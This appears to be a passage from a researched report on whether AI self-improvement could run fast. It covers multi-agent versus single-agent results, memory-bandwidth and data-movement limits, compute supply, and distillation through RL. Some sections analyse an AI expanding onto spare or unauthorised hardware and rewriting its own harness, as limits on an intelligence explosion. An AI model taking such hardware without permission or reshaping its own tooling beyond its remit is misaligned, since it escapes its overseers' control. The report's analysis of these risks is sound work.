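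Computers can already perform far more steps in a row than brains can in the same time. Neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 neural steps in a row, however many neurons take part. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor could run about 10<sup>14</sup> simple operations one after another in a day. He compared this with a conversation of one statement every five seconds for 150,000 years, which would contain only about 10<sup>12</sup> statements. But a processor's operations are much simpler than statements, and an AI may need a vast number of them for a single thought.

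Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that have to happen one after another. Engineers could not have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because jet planes depended on knowledge gained from the engine. He also pointed out that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, and inferred that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested another reason, that Intel might be waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

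Faster thinking doesn't help much if the thinker has to wait for something else. Yudkowsky expected that if all astronomers suddenly thought twice as fast, they would mainly become more frustrated by the shortage of telescope time. Theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme because it needs little equipment. He argued that most laboratories are probably closer to mathematics, since they close at night. If instruments were their main constraint, the instruments would run around the clock, as particle accelerators do.

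To illustrate the value of many minds, Yudkowsky used a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a chess master advised it. The team played far better than its best members could have alone. Kasparov still won, after 62 moves and four months, even though Yudkowsky estimated that the voters had about 10,000 times as many synapses as he did. Many of the voters, however, were too weak at chess to contribute much.

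Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, while the team could not see his thoughts. He admitted that this greatly weakened the evidence. The result is also weak evidence about identical copies of an AI. If one copy learned to play like Kasparov, all the others could have the same skill, whereas the World Team's members could only explain their ideas to each other in words.

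Yudkowsky thought that human science benefits much more from extra time than from extra scientists, and he saw two kinds of explanation. If discoveries have to build on one another, adding AIs would run into the same limit as adding people. If the cause is slow communication, poor funding decisions, or scientists' reluctance to give up old theories, AIs might avoid much of the problem. He favoured the second kind, but acknowledged that the sociology of science was not his field.

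He did not expect faster hardware to be a major continuing cause of an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms seemed more important to him, partly because they could reduce the number of serial steps in each thought. An AI trying to improve its own code could test a thousand independent changes at once, but it would have to wait for the results before making any change based on them.

### Groups of agents against a single agent

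Researchers can test directly whether several language model agents do better than one. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. The sets ranged from the most parallel, in which 18 jobs were independent of one another, to the most serial, in which 16 depended on others.

As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on the parallel sets and almost nothing on the serial ones. With the jobs assigned in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents divided the work among themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. The agents overwrote each other's files, started jobs before the necessary parts were ready, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. On the serial sets with assigned jobs, teams used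 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average but were only 1.13 times as fast.

These results concern time. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead tested which arrangement gives better answers for the same amount of computation. They gave single agents and five kinds of groups of agents equal budgets of thinking tokens, and asked questions that required combining several facts, such as finding the birthplace of the founder of a company that made a certain product.

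| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The groups scored higher at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. The single agent scored higher at 1,000 tokens, and the two were almost equal at 10,000. Some individual results differed from this pattern. On the harder set, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro often scored highest when two agents debated the answer.

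Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. If an agent writes a summary of its working text for another agent, the summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the text does. A single agent that makes perfect use of the full text can therefore do at least as well as an agent that sees only the summary. Real models don't make perfect use of long or confusing texts. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the text with random ones, a group of agents that worked through the problem in stages did better than a single agent.

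The range of results is wider when agents have to use tools and respond to what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of groups in 260 configurations with matched computation. On a test of financial analysis, the average success rate was 34.9% for one agent and 63.1% for a group with a coordinator. One agent in the group could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the effects on operations.

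The same approach did badly at planning tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players build objects from raw materials. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, and the groups between 17.0% and 34.6%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made it. A group assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were available immediately. The messages between the agents used up computation that they needed for planning.

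Across all six tests, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average combines very large gains and losses. Kim and colleagues found that groups usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. They tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so single agents may now exceed that level on more tasks. Their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

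Several agents sometimes do better than one for reasons unrelated to parallel work. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, studied an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its working text grows with every step, and it makes more mistakes as the text gets longer. A new agent can take over from a short summary, but the summary may leave out something important. Handing over helps when it prevents more mistakes than the missing information causes.

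In their illustrative example, an agent fails about 1% of the time at its first step and 19% of the time at its hundredth, and each handover removes about 2% of the remaining chance of success. A single agent would complete 100 steps without a mistake about once in 50,000 attempts, while a relay of agents that each take five steps would succeed about once in six.

Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on a real model. They measured how much long texts and handovers hurt its performance, and from this predicted that the relay would start to do better at about 10 steps. It did better at all three lengths they tested, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tried only one task and one model. Since the agents worked one after another, the gain came from shorter working texts and could have been had on a single processor.

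Other systems use several agents to save time, with mixed results. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *SquidAgent* that existing parallel systems often run slower than a single agent, because each new agent has to work out again what the coordinating agent already knew, and the agents' inconsistent results have to be reconciled. Their own system splits a stage of the work only if the expected saving outweighs this extra work. On average, it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found a limit in tests of building web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of each agent's work.

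## How do memory, data movement and the supply of hardware limit the process?

A language model writes a chain of reasoning one token at a time. On a single chip, most of the time per token goes into fetching the model's weights from memory, and far less into arithmetic. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would therefore hardly speed up the reasoning. Groups of chips have a similar problem, because each chip has to wait for results from the others.

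### Why a processor stands idle

An AI chip keeps a model's weights in memory chips beside the processor, because the processor has room for only a small part of them. To generate a token, the processor has to read every weight used in the calculation, and it has to read them again for the next token. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can read them.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on one H100, an Nvidia chip with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once takes

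$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{3.35\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 0.021\ \text{seconds}$$

or 21 milliseconds, so the model can write at most about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token is about 140 billion operations. At this precision an H100 can do up to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so it needs only 0.07 milliseconds for them, and its arithmetic units stand idle more than 99% of the time. A chain of 20,000 tokens takes about seven minutes. If the chip could do ten times as much arithmetic, it would still take about seven minutes.

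*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared the speed of two language models on an ordinary Intel processor. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one at a time. The models have similar dimensions and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to keep fetching its weights from memory.

### Batches, groups of chips and drafts

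The simplest remedy is batching, in which the chip reads each weight once and uses it for several texts. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on a single chip as

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the number of texts in the batch and *C* the number of operations per second. The first term is the time for reading and the second the time for arithmetic. The slower one sets the pace because the chip can do both at once.

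The two terms are equal when *b* is *pC*/2*B*, which is about 300 for the H100 in the example. The chip can then write the next token of 300 texts in the same 21 milliseconds, or about 14,000 tokens a second in total. Each text still grows by only 48 tokens a second. With more than 300 texts, the arithmetic takes longer than the data movement, so each text's next token takes longer to write and the chip time per token stops falling.

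Batching therefore helps with many short attempts at a problem much more than with one long chain of reasoning. A batch of 300 short attempts takes hardly longer than a single attempt, but a chain of reasoning with 300 times as many tokens takes at least 300 times as long.

A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights per token because each token uses only a few of the experts. Batching reduces this saving, since different texts in a batch use different experts. With 64 experts and two in use per token, a single text uses about 3% of the expert weights at each step. If the router chooses at random, a batch of 32 texts uses about 64% of them.

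Several chips can also divide one model, so that each reads its own share of the weights. Eight chips cut the reading time from 21 milliseconds to 2.6. But each chip then has only part of each result, and the chips have to combine the parts before the next calculation can start. In an ordinary transformer this happens about four times per layer, or 320 times per token in a model with 80 layers. The table applies a simplified formula of Erdil's to the example, assuming that a message takes one microsecond to pass between neighbouring chips.

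| Chips | Reading weights | Combining results | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0 ms | 48 |
| 8 | 2.6 ms | 1.2 ms | 264 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 310 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 208 |
| 256 | 0.1 ms | 9.6 ms | 103 |

Using more than about 16 chips slows the language model down, so it wouldn't help even if money were no concern. A better network layout would reduce the slowdown for large groups of chips. Erdil's fuller calculation, which includes other delays, gives a best number of 24 chips for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. It predicts a top speed of 189 tokens a second, including the speedup from a second model that drafts tokens ahead.

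When many chips share the work of reading the weights, faster memory also helps less. Erdil estimates that doubling the bandwidth would shorten the time per token by 20% or less when texts are short. The speed of services running on Groq's chips supports this. These chips keep the weights in memory on the processor itself, with a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times that of an H100. Yet the fastest service on Groq's chips was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest on Nvidia's. Each Groq chip also holds only about 230 megabytes, so storing 70 gigabytes of weights takes more than 300 chips.

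Drafting partly avoids the serial limit. A small, fast model writes the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass, reading its weights only once. It accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely the token was under each model. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token with one of its own and discards the rest of the draft. These rules give the output exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

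If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, one pass yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With an acceptance rate of 80%, which is typical, a draft of five tokens yields about 3.4. Even an endless draft would yield only five, because an early rejection makes the rest useless. The drafting takes time too. For a Llama model with 405 billion weights, Erdil calculates that drafting would raise the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost per token.

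### The stored record of earlier tokens

When a model writes its ten-thousandth token, it has to use the 9,999 before it. Each layer has two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called a key and a value. The layer compares the current token with each key to determine how relevant the earlier token is, then takes information from the corresponding value in proportion to that relevance. Recomputing all the keys and values at every step would be very wasteful, so the chip stores them in a key-value cache.

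The size of this cache follows from the model's dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, called key-value heads. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers. If every number takes up two bytes, one token needs

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 0.33 megabytes. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 43 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold this cache together with the 70 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example. A text of a million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes in this design, more than four H100s can hold.

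The chip also has to read the cache for every new token. At 3.35 terabytes a second, reading 43 gigabytes takes another 13 milliseconds. Batching doesn't reduce this time per text, because each text has its own cache. Three hundred texts of maximum length would need about 13 terabytes, the full memory of about 160 H100s. Running 300 attempts together, which was nearly as quick as running one, therefore saves much less time when each attempt is long.

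Erdil calculates this for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. At 100,000 tokens, each text's cache takes up 36 gigabytes, and with more than seven texts in a batch the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. If H100s rent for $2 an hour, the time spent reading caches would alone cost about $6 per million tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 shrinks the cache by storing a compressed version of the keys and values, which takes about 60 kilobytes per token compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. But attending to earlier tokens then takes several times as much arithmetic, so arithmetic can become the bottleneck again at lengths of only about ten thousand tokens.

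### Long texts, summaries and notes

Even with enough memory, a model may use a long text less well than a short one. This may be partly because the shares of attention a layer gives to all earlier tokens must add up to one. If a crucial token gets 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one, it receives half of the attention when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 1% when there are 100,000. A model can avoid this loss by learning to discriminate more sharply, but a longer text makes that harder. In their ledger experiment, Anchan and Sen also found more mistakes as the working text grew.

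Software can keep the text short by truncation, the crudest method, which drops the oldest part, or by compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. A model can also write notes or files outside its context and reread them when needed. GPT-6 Astra did this in one set-up for ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar game-like environments, where it could run its own code. In a maze game, according to ARC Prize, it wrote separate programs for finding its way, fighting guards and predicting patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Such files take up no room in the cache until the model reads them, but the model has to select the right information to save.

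OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case where software managed a model's context badly. ARC Prize's official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI says a fuller context can slightly impair performance too.

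OpenAI's researchers then kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The score compares a model's performance with that of people, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would get 48%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model could beat its official score. It also reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

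### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize itself ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, came from different effort levels, so the table compares the two harnesses at the same levels.

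| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| high | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, raising the effort level from no extra thinking to the maximum added 27.5 points, while switching to the Provider Adapter harness with no extra thinking added 61.5. In the Provider Adapter harness, the effort level made almost no difference, but scores were already so close to 100% that they had little room to rise. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

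With the effort level at "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that level presumably came from a better record of the game. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so Astra may also have been at a particular disadvantage without them. Context handling may matter less, or be harder to get right, in messier work than in these games, which have fixed rules and clear goals.

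Both scores are genuine, but the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter is better for finding out what one model can do with its own company's software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions only the 99.9% when it says the model "saturates" the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

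The same weights performed far better with less computation, so an AI that could rewrite its own harness might make similar gains without new chips.

### Arithmetic has grown faster than memory

Chip designers have long known about the imbalance between arithmetic and memory, which William Wulf and Sally McKee called the memory wall in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of the data it needs in a small, fast store and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five times as long as a calculation, the fetches alone take longer than all the calculations, and speeding up the processor doesn't help.

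The gap has since grown much wider. Gholami and colleagues compared the growth in the peak arithmetic speed of server chips with the growth in the speed of memory and of the links between chips.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.0 times | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Links between chips | 1.4 times | 30 times |

To keep a modern chip busy, a program therefore has to do about 600 times as many operations on each byte it reads as it did 20 years earlier. People who argue from Moore's law tend to cite only the growth in arithmetic, which greatly exaggerates how much faster a single chain of reasoning has become.

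These figures end in 2024, but the problem has continued. *Co-Fabric* (2026), a proposal for better connections between AI chips, says that processors spend a growing share of their time waiting for data, and that slow storage and slow links between machines make the wait longer. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a ten-year outlook for AI hardware, calls the memory wall a "perennial challenge" and recommends keeping the fastest memory close to the processor and adding slower, cheaper kinds behind it.

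Programmers can work around part of the gap. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the amount of data to read, usually with little loss of accuracy, although going below four bits is harder. During training, a program can also discard some intermediate results and compute them again later. According to Gholami and colleagues, this can cut memory use to a fifth while adding about 20% more computation, which is worthwhile when arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. However, each of these methods provides its saving only once.

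### Limits on a single training run

An AI that retrained itself on a much larger scale would run into the same problem between chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can become if it has to finish within three months.

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications but involves only about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> numbers. If developers use more chips to finish the same job sooner, each chip gets a smaller piece, and the data it moves shrinks more slowly than the arithmetic. Halving *n* leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. To keep an H100 chip busy instead of waiting for data, tables of one-byte numbers need to be about 900 numbers on a side. The links between machines are slower than memory, so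 pieces that depend on them must be even larger.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that Nvidia's H100 chips would start to lose much of their efficiency in training runs above about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, around a hundred times the largest run at the time. They put the limit at 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> for the older V100 and 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> for the A100, which came between the two. The H100's limit was slightly lower than the A100's because its arithmetic had improved more than its connections.

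Past this point, developers can still train larger models by accepting that their chips will be idle more of the time. Delay sets a firmer limit. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's standard case, a model has 100 layers and each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips take part. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can see at most about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. By a common rule, training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per weight, which gives a model of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> weights. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so the largest possible run is about

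$$6 \times (4.3\times10^{14}) \times (8.6\times10^{15}) \approx 2\times10^{31}\ \text{operations}$$

Both limits are rough, because small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The main uncertainty is how fast the batch can grow with the model before extra examples stop helping. Under a rule taken from work by the company DeepSeek, training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this "rather optimistic". The later finding that useful batch sizes grow with the amount of data supports some growth but doesn't establish how fast. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* repeated the limits of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations and suggested that developers might reach them in about three years.

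Better hardware would help most if several parts improved together. Cutting all delays to a tenth would raise the largest efficient run on H100s only to about 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Making the connections between all chips as fast as those within one machine would raise it to 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Money may run out first, since a run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

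Both limits are much lower if an AI has to retrain from scratch quickly. A shorter run has time for fewer steps, so the model sees less data, and the most efficient model for less data is also smaller. The limits therefore fall with the square of the time available. If a training run has to finish in nine days instead of 90, both limits fall to a hundredth, and the limit for efficient training is then about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2024.

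### How much hardware could an AI add?

A new program might spread to many computers at once if they already exist and are idle. Writers on AI call this spare capacity a hardware overhang. The larger the overhang, the more a single software advance could increase the total amount of machine thinking without anyone building more chips.

Training a model also creates an overhang, because training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. If its chips were equally efficient at both jobs, they could process 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. Erdil estimates that chips are three to five times less efficient at generating text than at processing input. Assuming a similar loss relative to training, the chips could still run about 24,000 to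 40,000 copies of the model at 48 tokens a second each. These copies would be no more intelligent than the original, and they would face all the difficulties of dividing work among agents.

In 2002, Yudkowsky imagined an AI expanding its hardware by hundreds of times. This was plausible for a small project, because it would have used a tiny share of the world's computers. An AI can expand onto existing hardware only until it uses every suitable chip, so a system that runs on 1% of them can grow at most a hundredfold, and one that runs on 25% can grow at most fourfold.

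The leading systems now train and run on some of the largest clusters that exist, so they have used up much of the overhang that Yudkowsky had in mind. Some remains within AI companies. If a company gives 5% of its chips to research by its own AI and the rest to customers, it could raise the AI's share twentyfold within days, but it would lose its revenue from those customers. Using other people's computers without permission would not add to the world's stock of chips, and the slow connections between those computers would make them hard to combine.

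Expanding computing power a hundredfold beyond what existing hardware can supply requires building more hardware. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer indefinitely.

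Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that computing power will grow more slowly as each expansion takes longer to prepare. Developers of leading models once needed to rent only a little compute. By the 2020s, they had to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips and wait for delivery, and further growth requires new data centres and more capacity to make chips. Investors also have reason to expand in steps of about tenfold, so that they can stop if the results disappoint, which means a thousandfold increase takes three rounds of planning and building.

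*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares these delays with those of software. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing as many chips as the world already has would take around a year. This estimate assumes that the stock of AI chips doubles about every 12 months, as Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doing. Building a new chip factory takes years. An AI that quickly designed a better chip would still have to wait for production, though it might find ways to shorten some of the steps. Software can improve without new hardware, so Davidson and colleagues expect self-improvement to begin there.

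Electricity is another constraint. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If each chip sustains 40% of its peak speed for two-byte numbers, a run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in three months needs about 6.4 million H100s. Together they would draw up to 4.5 gigawatts, about as much as four or five large nuclear reactors produce, not counting cooling and networking. More efficient chips would use less power, but manufacturers would still have to make just as many of them.

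Epoch AI's older forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, considered power, chip production, training data and delay together. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations could be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The technology news site The Decoder reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. The forecast estimated that there would be enough data for runs of between 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations, so data might also become the limit if the true figure is near the lower end.

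### Heat and the speed of light

Physics allows far more computation per joule than present chips achieve. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. An H100 chip at full power uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each operation on two-byte numbers. If ordinary circuits erase roughly a thousand bits per operation, the chip uses about 200,000 times the minimum.

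Davidson and colleagues similarly guess that chip technology could improve by a factor of about a million before it reaches effective physical limits. They estimate a further factor of about 100,000 from producing more chips on Earth, and another factor of a billion from capturing all of the sun's energy in space. These estimates are very uncertain because they are so far from anything people have built, but they suggest that fundamental energy limits won't stop an AI in its early rounds of self-improvement.

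Heat matters much sooner because it has to leave the chip. An H100 gives off roughly 85 watts per square centimetre of processor, about ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Stacking chips in three dimensions would shorten the distance between processors and memory, and *AI+HW 2035* describes this as essential for dealing with the memory wall. But a stack produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. Doubling each side of a cube of chips gives eight times as much heat and only four times as much surface, so engineers need to leave room for cooling, which spreads the processors out and makes signals travel further.

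Light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in optical fibre, so a signal takes at least about ten nanoseconds to cross the two metres between machines in neighbouring racks. A message between chips now takes about a microsecond, roughly a hundred times as long, and most of that delay comes from the electronics at both ends. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that engineers might cut the delay to a tenth of its present length, but probably no further without a quite different technology.

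Over longer distances, the speed of light becomes the constraint. A signal in fibre needs at least five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. If two data centres that far apart shared every layer of the 80-layer model, each token would need 320 exchanges and take at least 1.6 seconds, compared with about three milliseconds on 16 neighbouring chips. Splitting training between them would be easier, because chips that hold complete copies of the model need to combine their results only once per step. A single chain of reasoning would run much faster in one data centre, leaving the other free for different work.

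## Can the gains from extra thinking be made permanent?

When a model finds a proof after a thousand attempts, its weights stay the same, so it will probably need about as many attempts for the next proof of that kind. An AI that has to wait years for more chips would have good reason to avoid repeating such long searches. The usual way to do so is distillation, which means training a model on answers that took a lot of computation to find, so that it later produces such answers with little computation.

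Developers let the model search or think at length about many problems, keep the answers that a verifier accepts, and train the model on those answers. They can then repeat the process with the improved model, whose searches start from better guesses.

### One round with numbers

Suppose a model faces 100 geometry problems. Half of its attempts succeed on 40 easy problems, one in 20 succeeds on 40 hard ones, and none succeed on the remaining 20. With one attempt per problem, it solves 22 on average.

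Its developers have it make 20 attempts at every problem, or 2,000 in total. A proof checker accepts about 440 of them, 400 on easy problems and 40 on hard ones. The 40 proofs on hard problems cover about 26 different problems, because the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The developers keep one proof for each solved problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data, and train the model on the resulting 66 proofs.

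Suppose this raises the success rate to 70% on easy problems and 15% on hard ones, including new problems of the same kinds. The model now solves 34 problems in 100 at the first attempt. The old model needed just over three attempts to have a 15% chance of solving a hard problem, so the new one saves about two attempts per hard problem. After about 900 hard problems, the savings equal the 2,000 attempts, not counting the computing power used for training.

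In the next round, with 20 attempts per problem, the model should solve 38 of the 40 hard problems on average, up from 26. But the 20 impossible problems have added nothing to the training material, and researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can ever make such problems solvable.

### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). It started with a neural network that played at random and had no human games to learn from. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these estimates to decide which continuations to examine, and evaluates about 1,600 positions before each move.

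The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, so its choices can serve as lessons. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead, likes what it finds, and spends 60% of its effort on that move. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60%. The program plays both sides of each game to the end, and the rules of Go determine the winner. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training reduces

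$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

where *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, *v* is the network's prediction of that result, π<sub>*a*</sub> is the probability that the search gave to move *a*, and *p<sub>a</sub>* is the network's own probability for it. The actual result matters because the search relies on the network's evaluations and could otherwise repeat their mistakes indefinitely.

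In its first three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. They rated players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
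| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone, which played its most probable move, was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched ahead using 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore built into the weights much of what once took a large search. But the network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker without its search. It would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, if the Elo formula holds over so wide a gap.

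Some of the strength came from better design. Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's structure on the same games, and each added about 600 points.

Thomas Anthony and colleagues had published the same basic method earlier in 2017 under the name expert iteration, and applied it to Hex. They called the slow search the expert and the fast network the apprentice. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a similar loop, called STaR, to teach a language model to reason. The model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that had led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there, so that it could learn from hard questions too. But faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, and the model is then trained on that as well.

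### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Most reasoning models now learn through reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The program then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in the others less likely. Unlike in STaR, the model also learns from its wrong attempts.

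*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying RL to a model that had only been pre-trained. The rewards came from simple rules, and the training used no examples of worked reasoning. The paper reports that this training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. A majority vote among many attempts raised it to 86.7%, so here too, extra thinking still helped after training.

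R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the final model, R1, the company first trained on a few thousand readable examples and then used RL. Next, it had the model generate many answers and trained on the good ones, together with material unrelated to reasoning. This was an explicit distillation step, like the one in the geometry example. A second stage of RL followed.

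*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL for R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or only 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. Developers have since used far more. OpenAI, for example, used over ten times as much compute for RL on o3 as on o1. Training has also moved from single answers to long tasks in which an agent uses tools, so it is harder to tell which of the agent's many steps deserve the reward.

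### How far more training goes

To find out what additional RL buys, Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights learning mathematics. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had kept out of the training. For a fixed model and set of training problems, the success rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* closely followed

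$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

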